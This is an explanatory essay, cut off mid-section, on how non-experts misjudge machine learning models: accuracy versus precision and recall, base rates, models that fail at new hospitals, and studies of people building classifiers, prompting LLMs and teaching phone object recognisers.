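# What non-experts get wrong about machine learning models: accuracy, trust and machine reasoning

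## How a model learns and how its quality is measured

In machine learning, developers make a computer program by fitting its behaviour to examples instead of writing out rules for it. The resulting program is called a model. People use models to read X-rays, filter email, compare faces and, in chatbots, answer questions on almost anything. Many of the people who build, buy, supervise or consult models have no formal training in machine learning. Researchers have found that these non-experts, even those who are excellent programmers, doctors or lawyers, misjudge models in recurring ways. Some treat percentage accuracy as the only measure of a model's quality, and some trust a model more than its performance warrants or credit it with reasoning it does not do. Understanding why these are mistakes, and when they are not, takes a little knowledge of how developers make and test models.

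### Fitting and testing

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as ill and healthy. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed one of the earliest, the Perceptron, a machine with 400 light sensors that took in an image of 20 by 20 pixels and assigned it to one of two classes. According to the textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), the machine multiplied each pixel by an adjustable number, added up the results, and chose a class according to whether the total was positive. Whenever it got an example wrong, it shifted the numbers slightly towards the right answer. Nobody specified what distinguished the classes. Today's image models have millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, but developers still fit them by small corrections of this kind, a process called "learning".

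A model can get all its training examples right and still do no better than guessing on new ones. Hardt and Recht describe an experiment in which researchers took 50,000 small photographs in ten classes and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so there was nothing to learn. An ordinary image model trained on these photographs fitted the random labels perfectly, but it was right on only about 10% of new photographs, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. When trained with the correct labels, the same kind of model also scored 100% on its training photographs, but it was right on 86% to 89% of new ones.

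For this reason, developers keep back some labelled examples as test data and judge the model on those. Overfitting means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new cases suffers. Textbooks traditionally describe a U-shaped curve, in which errors on new cases first fall and then rise as a model gets more complex. Hardt and Recht point out that large modern models often do not follow this curve, and that many fit their training data exactly and still do well on new cases. So a perfect training score is not proof of overfitting or of quality, and developers can judge either only by the model's score on unseen cases.

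### Two models and 10,000 people

Even a score on unseen cases depends on what the tester counts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people screened for a disease are ill. The base rate, the share of them who have the disease, is 1%. Model A labels everyone healthy. Model B flags 90 of the 100 ill people and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
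| Healthy people flagged | 0 of 9,900 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Accuracy (share of all cases in which the output is correct) | 99% | 94.95% |
| Sensitivity, or recall (share of ill people that the model flags) | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity (share of healthy people that the model leaves unflagged) | 100% | 95% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (share of alarms that are right) | no alarms | about 15% |

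Model A has the higher accuracy, but it finds none of the people who are ill. Its 99% comes almost entirely from the fact that almost everyone is healthy. Google includes nearly the same case in its teaching material for developers and calls such a model useless, though it accepts accuracy as a rough guide when the two classes are about equally common. Novices often judge the models they build by accuracy alone, but specialists do it too. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) cites a survey of 517 research papers on such lopsided data. In 201 of them, the researchers used accuracy as a measure, although they all knew their data were lopsided.

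Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because both sound like "how often the model is right about ill people". Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model flags, while precision is the share of flagged people who are ill. A patient flagged by model B needs to know the precision. Of the 585 people the model flags, 90 are ill, so the patient has about a 15% chance of being ill. Someone who hears that the model "catches 90% of cases" and concludes that the patient is 90% likely to be ill has overestimated the risk about sixfold.

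Precision also moves with the base rate, even if the model stays exactly as it was:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose model B has the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. It would flag 1,800 of 2,000 ill people and 400 of 8,000 healthy ones. About 82% of the people it flags would be ill, up from 15%. Its accuracy would hardly change (94%, down from 94.95%), so someone who looked only at accuracy would miss the difference.

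Whether B is better than A depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed illness as *c* units, model A does 100*c* units of harm, because it misses 100 people. Model B misses ten and raises 495 false alarms, which adds up to 10*c* + 495. The totals are equal when *c* is 5.5, so B is the better model, despite its lower accuracy, if missing an ill person is more than 5.5 times as bad as alarming a healthy one. If the disease kills and an alarm leads to a cheap blood test, *c* is far above 5.5. It may be below 5.5 if an alarm leads straight to risky surgery for a mild complaint, and patients would then be better off without B. Flagging all 10,000 people would raise 9,900 false alarms and miss nobody, which does less harm than B once *c* passes about 940.

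Doctors disagree about how many unnecessary operations are acceptable for each necessary one. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common rule is to perform advanced surgery when the estimate reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to three for every two necessary ones. The model's test results cannot determine which threshold is right.

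The ovarian model, like most classifiers, outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a positive result. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores rank cases, without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. A high AUC does not make a model useful, as Van Calster and colleagues show with a thought experiment. If all the ovarian model's probabilities were divided by 100, the ranking and therefore the AUC would stay the same, but even women at extreme risk would fall below the threshold for surgery.

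### When the setting changes

Test data normally come from the same source as the training data, so a good test score is evidence of how the model performs on data from that source and may not hold at a different hospital. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

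Part of the explanation is that 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A second model correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two places, helped by the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture. To test the idea, Zech and colleagues built artificial samples with different pneumonia rates at the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the original hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

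This is a different fault from overfitting, as Zech and colleagues stress. All their scores came from X-rays that the models had not seen in training, so a buyer who asked whether the models had been tested on fresh data would truthfully be told yes.

The share of alarms that are right also depends on the base rate. A model that the team trained only on NIH X-rays caught 95% of pneumonia cases at both the NIH and Mount Sinai, with the alarm threshold set separately for each. Its alarms were right 1.5% of the time at the NIH and 40% of the time at Mount Sinai, even though it was somewhat worse at ranking patients at Mount Sinai.

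Newer models have the same problem. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The models' rankings mostly held up at the new hospitals, and in Hanoi the average AUC even rose, probably because radiologists there had labelled the test images more carefully. But the alarm thresholds did not carry over. For oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, one model's sensitivity fell from 42% at the NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, or about one case in 121, while its AUC for the same condition stayed above 0.82. A hospital that had checked only the AUC would not have known that the alarm missed nearly every case.

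How often this happens is less certain. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, covers only six studies. All six found lower performance at outside hospitals, but some of the drops were small. One model's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. In the worst case, specificity fell from 94% to 70% while sensitivity held steady, so the model wrongly flagged 30 of every 100 healthy people instead of 6.

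### Models that produce text

A large language model (LLM), the core of a chatbot, is also fitted to examples. Developers train it to predict the next piece of a text, and then train it further to follow instructions. Unlike a classifier, it produces text, and nobody fixes its uses in advance. The same model may be used to correct a spreadsheet formula and to give advice on a divorce, which makes its quality much harder to measure. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that an answer can be partly correct, and that creative or ethical questions may have no agreed correct answer. Without a list of correct answers, developers cannot calculate sensitivity or precision. They do score LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but a model's score on one set of tasks may be a poor guide to its performance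 on another. Nor can readers reliably judge an answer by its wording, since an LLM can present an invented fact as fluently and confidently as a true one.

### False beliefs and wrong actions

People often confuse overtrust with overreliance. Overtrust is the belief that a model is more reliable than it is. For cars, *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (2018) defines it as a driver trusting the system with a driving task that it cannot handle. Overreliance is the behaviour of following a model's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also treat overreliance as a behaviour, but they use the word slightly more broadly, to include handing a model a task it should not have.

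Overtrust can produce overreliance, but either can occur alone. A driver may trust a system far too much and never meet the situation in which it fails. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also rely on models to save time or reduce their workload. A doctor who knows Model B's precision exactly, and who sends all 585 people it flags for a blood test, acts on 495 wrong outputs. She has no false beliefs about the model, and if the blood test is cheap, she is doing the right thing.

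A belief about a model is a misconception only if it was false of that system at the time. The claim that Chapagai's model catches about two in five cases of oedema was true at the NIH but badly wrong at Stanford. The date matters as much as the place, because developers keep replacing their models. A remark about what chatbots cannot do may be correct when someone makes it and out of date a year later.

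An incident shows a misconception only if there is evidence of what the people involved believed. Damage or a failure to check is not enough. Ibrahim and colleagues had three LLMs sort 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and count those in which people relied on a system without adequately checking it. The yearly number grew as AI spread. But the count only measures what people did, and they may have left an output unchecked because of misplaced trust, a deadline or an employer's orders. Telling these causes apart requires an interview, a questionnaire, testimony, or a prediction that someone made before seeing the result.

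Written statements also need careful reading. In 1958, after Rosenblatt and the US Navy presented the Perceptron to the press, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy had revealed the "embryo" of a computer that it expected to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The line, which Hardt and Recht reprint, is a wild forecast about later machines, not evidence that anyone at the presentation thought the Perceptron's 400 light sensors were conscious.

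## People who build models for their own work

Much of the evidence that non-experts judge a model's quality only by its percentage accuracy comes from one study, *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018). Earlier researchers had mostly watched crowd workers carry out prescribed tasks, but Yang's team looked for non-experts who were building models to solve their own problems. They found, among others, a manager who wanted a chatbot to answer questions about personnel policy and a botanist who wanted to detect sick plants.

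The team interviewed 14 non-experts, all users of commercial machine learning services, and ten data science consultants, whom some of the non-experts had hired. They also sat in on two meetings between clients and consultants. To reach more people, they advertised a survey on two Reddit boards for hobbyists and on the mailing lists of a large technology company and two universities. The main question was open-ended and asked people to describe a recent machine learning project in detail, and 98 self-declared non-experts gave usable answers.

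### From data to a percentage

Most of these people started from data they already had, without a clear goal. The consultants said that the vast majority of their clients also arrived with data and wanted machine learning without knowing exactly what for. The non-experts then searched for a tutorial or a public script that solved a similar problem and adapted it. They thought of a learning algorithm as a device that takes in data and gives back predictions and a score. If the score was too low, they adjusted the algorithm's settings or changed the goal to one their data could support. Nearly half of the survey respondents tried only one algorithm.

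This approach can go wrong before any training begins. The botanist planned to film her plants and "just collect the data that we (biologists) use now", without asking whether a model could learn a plant's health from such data. The consultants considered the work before training the hardest part of a project and spent up to two months on it. One had a rule of thumb that if a person cannot tell two kinds of sentence apart, the categories are too fine for a model. Another, who was building a model to predict machine failures, asked the client how much money catching 20% of them would save, and whether catching 10% would justify more investment. An accuracy figure would not have answered these questions, which are about sensitivity and cost.

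When a model's performance stalled, the only remedy most non-experts knew was to add more data. That could mean more examples or more features, the measurable properties that a model takes as input, such as how often a word occurs in a message. Nobody in the interviews or the survey had ever removed or simplified a feature. Some people who ran out of things to add turned to deep learning, which uses larger and more complex models. One software engineer spent a week on features, saw no improvement and decided that features were useless.

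More data often helps, but whether it does depends on why the model is failing. In the screening example, another 10,000 healthy people would teach a model little about the 100 who are ill. More X-rays from the same two American hospitals would not have removed the link between hospital and pneumonia that misled Zech's model. One consultant complained that clients expected a "white list of examples" to improve a model, by which Yang and colleagues mean examples only of what the client wants to find. A model also needs examples of what it should not detect. The consultants started from a simple model and changed one component at a time so that they could tell which change had caused a problem.

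### When the percentage "looked good"

Yang and colleagues found that most of the non-experts considered their work finished once the model reached a "good enough" percentage accuracy. Almost all saw that percentage as the only measure of success, and some put the model to use as soon as it "looked good". None mentioned overfitting or worried about how the model would do on new data, and some said they struggled with the idea of unseen data.

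None of the non-experts interviewed expressed any doubt that their model was valid, however little experience they had. They trusted their results more than the consultants did. The consultants thought that this trust came from taking part. To win a client's confidence, they reported findings often and presented the model after every round of corrections. They also kept it explainable even when that made it perform worse. Seeing the model at every stage may teach a client about its errors, but it doesn't replace testing the model on new cases. Yang and colleagues suspected that building a model itself raises trust in it, and called for someone to test this.

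The consultants expected things to go wrong, and almost all of them built checkpoints into a project. One consultant would not train a model if, for example, too many values were missing from the data. The consultants also explained each step to people who knew the subject, so that someone could object if a step made no practical sense. After deployment, they monitored the incoming data and the model's performance for weeks. This guards against changes in the data after testing, which even a properly conducted test can miss.

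### A sound detector for one home

The non-experts' approach sometimes worked well. One of them, a developer, wanted his home to alert him to events such as the microwave finishing. He recorded sound, labelled stretches of the recording by event, and trained a model on them. The model worked well only in his own home, which was enough because he had no plans to use it anywhere else.

A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere has to worry about whether the model will work on its own patients. The developer trained his model on data from the kitchen where he was going to use it. If he bought a microwave with a different sound, he could record that sound and retrain the model.

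Percentage accuracy would still have been a poor guide for him. Suppose the microwave sounds ten times a day, for one second each time. A detector that never reported anything would be wrong for only ten of the day's 86,400 seconds, so its accuracy would be about 99.99%. He would have found it useless on the first day, because he would have heard the microwave and received no alert. He could safely do without recall and precision because he would notice the errors at home, and the worst they could cause was a cold dinner. A manager whose model sorts job applications can't rely on noticing errors, because if the model rejects a good candidate, the manager will probably never find out.

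### How much the interviews can support

Yang and colleagues do not report how many models failed after deployment, and they describe no measured harm. They are also vague about how many people relied on accuracy alone, writing "many" in the summary and "almost all" in the findings. Their claim about deployment is based on the interviews, so the "number of cases" cannot be large, and what happened to those models afterwards is unknown.

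The survey answers are weaker evidence on overfitting than they seem. People asked to describe a project may leave out much of what they know, so not mentioning overfitting doesn't show that they were unaware of it. Yang and colleagues also note that the public scripts people adapted often contained ready-made evaluation methods. A script may set aside test data automatically, in which case the percentage that "looked good" was a score on unseen cases, even if the person reading it did not know that. The interviews are better evidence because the researchers could ask follow-up questions, but they covered only 14 non-experts.

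The same paper also reports that many participants built models solely to learn something from their data and did not focus on accuracy at all. The manager of a mortgage website, for instance, wanted to know why visitors abandoned their applications halfway. Accuracy may have been the only measure these participants knew, but some of them did not care about it. It still mattered for their purpose, because a model that cannot predict what new visitors will do is a poor guide to why earlier visitors left.

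Most of the participants were trained software engineers, and only one of the 98 survey respondents could not program, so the study provides little evidence about people without technical skills. It does suggest that programming skill does not protect people from these mistakes. Some of the comparison with experts comes from the consultants. Their account may be accurate, but they are not neutral, because they make their living from the difference in expertise between themselves and their clients.

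### What teaching and experience change

If people rely on accuracy because nobody has taught them other measures, a short course should help. In *What are they not telling me?*, Cinca, Costanza and colleagues (2025) gave 20 novices a tutorial designed to take about two hours. It covered test data, the confusion matrix (a table of how often a model mistakes each category for each of the others) and cross-validation (repeating the test several times, holding back a different part of the data each time). The novices practised on measurements of 150 flowers, then built a model to recognise ten kinds of hand-drawn shape, such as triangles and circles, from 10,000 artificially generated examples. Thirteen of the 20 finished.

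Some of the teaching worked. All 19 participants who answered the question about why separate test data are useful got it right. In an interview afterwards, 15 of the 20 described a sound procedure for building a model from a large set of bicycle-hire records, including a test on separate data. Yang's participants had not mentioned such a test, so the idea of unseen data does not seem hard to teach, at least to a group in which nearly half had a doctorate.

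The novices had talked about the risk of bias, but they simply chose the model with the highest accuracy. Some also wanted to remove unusual cases because these lowered performance, without asking whether the cases were genuine. One said that outliers should always go because they would "really mess your dataset". Deleting them can raise the score but leave the model unprepared for such cases in use.

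It was reasonable for participants to choose the most accurate model, because the exercise was to build an accurate model and nothing in it made one error worse than another. Accuracy also suited the flower data they had practised on, which had 50 flowers from each of three species. Eleven participants said that the accuracy a model needs might depend on its purpose, and gave bicycle hire as a case where mistakes matter little. They understood that some errors are more serious than others, but had no occasion to use the idea. An exercise with one rare and dangerous category would have been a better test of whether they could.

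Researchers can overstate a finding when they repeat it. Cinca and colleagues, for example, cite Yang's paper for the statement that novices "often deploy problematic models", but the paper reports an uncounted number of cases among 14 people, which is too little evidence for that claim.

People with more experience check more. Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 people who used automated machine learning at work. This software chooses and tunes a model for the user, and its makers promote it as a way for ordinary people to build models. A software engineer in finance ran the same credit applications through the new model and an older, trusted one, and treated a large difference between the scores as a warning. Others compared the model's progress on training data with its progress on test data, a standard way to spot overfitting. The interviewees had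 between two and 16 years of experience in machine learning, and some had to explain their results to clients, so their caution doesn't show what a beginner would do with the same software.

One data scientist in these interviews complained that his platform had reported only precision. He knew which measures were missing, but a beginner whose tool displays a single number has little reason to suspect that there are others. Some of the reliance on accuracy may therefore come from the tools rather than from their users' beliefs.

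Some people trained in machine learning also equate trust in a model with its accuracy. In *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) found this in seven of the 15 people they interviewed, who were ten students who had taken a course in machine learning or data science and five engineers who worked in the field. All 15 had just judged three models that recognised objects in small photographs, with accuracies of 51%, 65% and 83%. They also considered how plausible and serious each error was, and found mistaking a cat for a dog more forgivable than mistaking a cat for an aeroplane.

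Comparing these 15 people with Yang's non-experts doesn't show that training teaches people to weigh errors, because Heuer and Breiter interviewed nobody without training and the two groups saw different things. Heuer and Breiter's participants looked at the model's answers one photograph at a time, while Yang's looked at a percentage. People without training might weigh errors just as carefully if somebody showed them the errors, and studies of people who build models by writing instructions suggest that they do.

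### Building a model by writing instructions

Someone who wants a classifier can now write a description of what they want, called a prompt, and have an LLM apply it to each new case, instead of training a model. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with two older ones. The researchers asked 37 people who could not program, most of them undergraduates, to imagine that they had posted YouTube videos about gun control and were getting many unpleasant comments. Each participant first marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove", then had 15 minutes with each of three tools to build a filter that would agree with those decisions. They labelled further comments as training data with one tool, wrote keyword rules with another, and wrote prompts for a 2023 version of GPT-4 with the third.

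The three kinds of filter differed in average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But the filters built by prompting had a recall 23 percentage points higher than those built from rules, and 21 points higher than those trained on labels. Their precision did not differ reliably from that of either. Participants wanted to remove about 35 of the 100 comments on average, so prompting caught roughly eight more unwanted comments than rules did. Since accuracy was nearly the same, it must also have removed roughly eight more comments that people wanted to keep. These counts are only rough calculations from averages, but someone who compared accuracy alone would miss the difference entirely. A person who gets threats may accept losing eight harmless comments to remove eight vile ones, while someone who wants a lively discussion may not.

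Participants did notice that some errors are more serious than others. One was annoyed that the LLM could not distinguish calling someone a fool from an attack that might do real harm. The same participant worried that a model trained on labelled comments might learn to remove anything about Texas if all the unwanted ones happened to mention it. Zech's team had found the same fault in the pneumonia model, which used the hospital as a clue to the disease. This participant had no training and could not program, so a non-expert can grasp the idea. People may just need a reason to think about it, and these participants had spent the session looking at individual comments.

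Improving a prompt was harder than writing the first version. After five minutes, the filters were on average within 5% of their best overall score. People then tended to add new categories of unwanted comment instead of refining the existing ones, which they found more tiring. Their filters caught more unwanted comments, but precision stalled or fell. This resembles the habit of adding data that Yang described, except that people here added instructions. Some people pasted a comment that the filter had missed into the prompt and were baffled when it still got through.

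Because Wang and colleagues had every participant label 100 comments before building anything, their experiment cannot show how people test a filter on their own. Lee and Kahng (2025) came closer in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*. They asked 16 students in South Korea to write a prompt for moderating comments on a website. In one condition, the students had ten minutes and had to think up their own test comments. They ended with about eight on average, including three the researchers had supplied. Only about a quarter of the test comments ever exposed an error by the model.

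Afterwards the students judged 20 real comments themselves, and Lee and Kahng compared these judgements with the model's. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Unlike accuracy, F1 doesn't count the cases that a model correctly leaves unflagged. In the screening example, Model A, which flagged nobody, would score 0, and Model B would score about 0.26. The students' prompts averaged 0.56. For four of the 16 students, the model gave the same answers on all 20 comments with their final prompt as with the default prompt they had started from.

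When software suggested difficult comments for them to judge, the same students collected about 14 test cases and averaged 0.69. The software also suggested changes to the prompt, so the larger set of tests may not be the only reason for that score. All the students had taken a university AI course or had equivalent experience, and complete beginners might well have done worse without help.

A more capable LLM would not remove the need for such tests. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, at least a quarter of the participants disagreed with the majority on half of the comments. A vague prompt doesn't contain enough information for any model to predict which side its owner would take. The owner has to look at cases to find out, and often hasn't decided before then.

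### Professionals test informally too

Some experts also test LLMs casually. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on LLMs, including engineers, data scientists, designers and marketing staff. The interviewees' methods ranged from "vibe checks" (trying some inputs and judging the answers by feel) to systematic evaluation. The paper cites research at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which product teams spent about 77% of their testing effort on manual checks and only 36% had proper means of evaluation.

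Van der Maden and colleagues defend the vibe check as a sensible response to a technology whose answers vary and often cannot be marked right or wrong. It is a useful first step, because someone who has not yet seen any answers may not know what to measure, but their defence is a weak reason to stop there. A few trials can reveal that a chatbot is rude, but they are unlikely to reveal an error that occurs once in 200 conversations. Some of the interviewees did collect test results but could not act on them, because they could not tell whether a wrong answer came from the prompt, the documents that the product had looked up or the LLM itself. Yang's non-experts were in much the same position when they responded to every failure by adding data.

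Many people now also use an LLM to write a whole application for them (vibe coding). The result is usually an ordinary program, not a model, but its maker still has to decide whether it works. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a woman with no background in software who built an app for managing school trips. She wrote a specification, had Google's AI Studio produce the app, tested it and got its bugs fixed, although the tool made significant mistakes. Her success shows that this is possible, but one case doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that almost anybody can do it.

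Apps of this kind are easier to test informally than classifiers are. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) points out that an app with buttons and screens is hard to write but easy to check by using it. The developer with the sound detector had the same advantage. But using an app does not reveal faults that never appear on the screen. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports that industry teams found early versions of products that "look done" had repeatedly failed basic security scans. Some had no authentication, so the program did not check who was using it. A teacher who uses her own app will soon notice if a pupil is missing from the list for a trip, but nothing on the screen will show her if strangers can read the list too.

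## People who teach a phone to recognise objects

Yang and colleagues relied on people's descriptions for most of their participants' projects. In studies of machine teaching, where a person builds a model by choosing and labelling examples for it, researchers can look at the examples themselves. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) argued that ordinary people should be able to do this work, because there are far too few experts to build all the models that people want. One use is a phone app for blind people, who photograph a few tins or jars that feel alike, name each one, and get a model that can tell them apart.

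Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, had 100 sighted people try an app for teaching a phone to recognise objects. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Fifty-one had never heard of machine learning or did not know what it does, 48 had a broad understanding of it, and one claimed extensive knowledge.

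Each participant chose three objects of the same kind, such as three spice jars or three cereal boxes, and took 30 photos of each to train a model. The researchers asked for a model that would recognise the objects "anywhere, anytime, for anyone". Participants then tested the model with 15 new photos, five per object, and saw the name it gave for each. After saying what they would do differently, they trained a second model from scratch with another 90 photos and tested it. The researchers promised a bonus of $2 if the first model passed a "robustness test" and $3 if the second did better, but there was no such test, because everyone had different objects. The researchers only checked that the photos were genuine.

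### Why thirty copies teach little more than one

Ninety photos are far too few to train an image model from scratch, so the app started from Inception V3, a Google network already trained on a large collection of labelled pictures called ImageNet. The network processes a picture in layers, and all but the last turn it into a long list of numbers, called features, that describe its colours, edges and shapes. For each possible answer, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then converts the scores into probabilities. Hong and colleagues replaced only this last layer, using a new one with three possible answers. The app fitted the new layer's weights to the participant's photos in 500 small steps and left the earlier layers unchanged.

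In the usual method of fitting such a layer, each photo changes each weight by a small amount:

change in weight = step size × (target − probability) × feature

The target is 1 for the object in the photo and 0 for the other two, and the probability is what the layer currently gives each object. Two almost identical photos have almost identical features, so they push the weights in the same direction. The average push from 30 such photos is about the same as from one.

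Near-identical photos can also leave the model relying on an irrelevant feature. Suppose someone takes 30 photos of a red jar of paprika beside a black stove and 30 of a green jar of oregano on a white table. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the model uses only two features, the redness of the jar and the darkness of the background. Both are 1 in every photo of paprika and 0 in every photo of oregano, so their weights get the same corrections. If the weights start out equal, they end up equal. The model then gives the same score to a photo of the paprika on the white table (features 1 and 0) and a photo of the oregano beside the stove (0 and 1), so it can't tell the jars apart. If the person had photographed both jars in both places, only redness would have separated them, and the weight for the background would have stayed small.

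After their model confused two spices in testing, one participant similarly suspected that the black stove behind the curry looked like the black cap on the cumin.

The experiment provides little direct evidence that varied photos produce a better model. Hong and colleagues looked for habits that went with a high test score. The only variation in the training photos that clearly helped was in the amount of light, and only four people had tried that. Models trained on many photos with plain backgrounds did somewhat worse. But everyone took their own test photos, so a model that would work anywhere had little chance to outscore one that worked in only one place. *How do People Train a Machine?* (Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2021), in which 12 novices taught a model to recognise sketches, also found that variability affected performance.

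### What people varied

Two researchers examined the photos for differences of four kinds, which they chose because people can recognise an object despite all four.

| Difference between photos | Participants, first training set | Participants, first test set |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the object in the picture | 65 | 57 |
| Viewpoint (side, angle or position in the frame) | 63 | 49 |
| Location | 39 | 21 |
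| Lighting | 19 | 6 |
| At least one of these | 77 | 70 |
| None | 23 | 30 |

Most people without training in machine learning therefore had roughly the right idea, and 52 of the 100 wrote that variety in angle, distance, background or something similar was important. But only 11 varied all four things in their training photos. The count of 77 is also generous, because it includes any participant who had two differing photos among the 30 of a single object, even if the rest were the same.

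Knowing a little about machine learning may have helped. Among the 48 people with a broad understanding of it, eight (17%) varied nothing, compared with 15 (29%) of the 51 who knew less. The groups are too small to be sure that the difference is real, and even in the better-informed group, only eight people varied everything.

Some participants avoided variation on purpose. One wanted the pictures to look similar and wrote, "I figured I needed to be consistent". Another thought it important to keep them the same. This misconception about consistency is the belief that a model learns an object best from the same picture over and over. Hong and colleagues call it "prevalent" in their discussion, but they write in their introduction that "few" people held it. "Few" fits the data better, since only five of the 23 people who varied nothing mentioned consistency. Others in this group wrote about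 clear pictures, good framing or a visible label. One recommended different angles despite having taken none, then varied the photos in the second round. Some may have wanted to finish a paid task quickly, since the fastest way to take 30 photos is to stand still and keep tapping.

The belief is reasonable in some settings. A camera fixed above a conveyor belt always photographs packages from the same distance and in the same light, so its model should be trained on photos that match those conditions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a model does better when its training and test photos are alike, provided that both represent real use. The participants were wrong to apply this to a phone that was supposed to work anywhere.

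Consistency also helps when it means treating all the objects alike, and many more people failed to do this. Forty-seven varied the photos of one or two objects but not of all three. If someone photographs the paprika all over the house and the oregano only on the kitchen table, the model may learn that an unfamiliar background means paprika. Only 30 people varied their photos evenly across the three objects.

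### Testing on familiar ground

Participants varied their test photos less than their training photos. Some drop in variety was likely because they took only five test photos of each object. But 30 of them did not vary the test photos at all, so they never checked whether the model could recognise an object from another side or in another room, even though that was the assignment.

Hong and colleagues scored the models with the F-score, which combines precision and recall and which Lee and Kahng also used for comment filters. An F-score of 1 means no mistakes, while guessing among three objects would give about a third. The models averaged 0.746 in the first round and 0.749 in the second, so retraining made practically no difference.

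*Exploring Machine Teaching for Object Recognition with the Crowd* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a preliminary report on the same participants, gives an average F-score of 0.83 for the first round. That is hard to reconcile with the average precision of 0.82 and recall of 0.79 printed beside it, because an F-score cannot be higher than the midpoint between precision and recall. The figure in the later report is safer to use.

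After the first test, 22 participants said they would change nothing, some because they were satisfied and others because they had no idea what to change. Their models had an average F-score of 0.98 on their own test photos, or about one wrong answer for every three or four people. The other 78 participants' models must have averaged about 0.68. So the 22 read their results correctly, and those results gave them little reason to change anything.

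Their scores cannot show that the models were robust. Fifteen photos are a small test, even for the conditions in which they were taken. A model that is wrong on 18% of such photos will still get all 15 right about one time in 20. Photos taken beside the stove also cannot show how well the model works on the white table, however many there are. The 22 may have trained their models well, tested them on easy photos, or picked objects that are easy to tell apart. The last explanation has some support, since 38 of the other 78 participants had chosen spices, whose jars often look alike. Hong and colleagues suspect that easy tests kept people satisfied, but their figures on narrow testing describe all 100 participants, not these 22 alone. Separating the explanations would require a common set of test photos, which the researchers could not make because everybody's objects were different.

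Testing on their own photos also gave people little incentive to improve. Another 22 said they would add variety, and 13 of them added a new kind of variety in the second round. Anyone who did this and then tested in the usual spot would have seen no benefit. Fewer people varied the background in the second round than in the first. Hong and colleagues suspect that participants were trying to raise their scores by making the training photos more like the test photos. That is possible, but the evidence is weak, because the drop was the only clear change among the 25 photo features they compared, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

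These people were not especially overconfident. After the first training round but before the test, the researchers asked participants how certain they were that their models were robust, and 62 were uncertain or very uncertain, according to the 2019 report. Yang's interviewees, by contrast, had expressed no doubt about models they had built for their own use. Building a model evidently does not make everyone trust it, at least not within half an hour. But participants' certainty had no visible connection with how well their models later performed.

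People who need an app to tell them which jar is which don't seem to test it any harder than sighted crowdworkers, who have little use for it. In an earlier experiment, Kacorri and colleagues had eight blind people train recognisers for 15 objects. Hong and colleagues report that these people, like the crowdworkers, exaggerated the variety in their training photos and then left it out of their tests. Blind users also can't look through their photos to see what is missing. *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (2022) presents an app that describes their training photos to them, so that they can review the set and train again.

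### Reading the label and opening the jar

The second misconception Hong and colleagues report is that the machine can reason. Some participants seemed to think the model would read the words on a package, and some photographed both a container and its contents, as if the model could connect the two.

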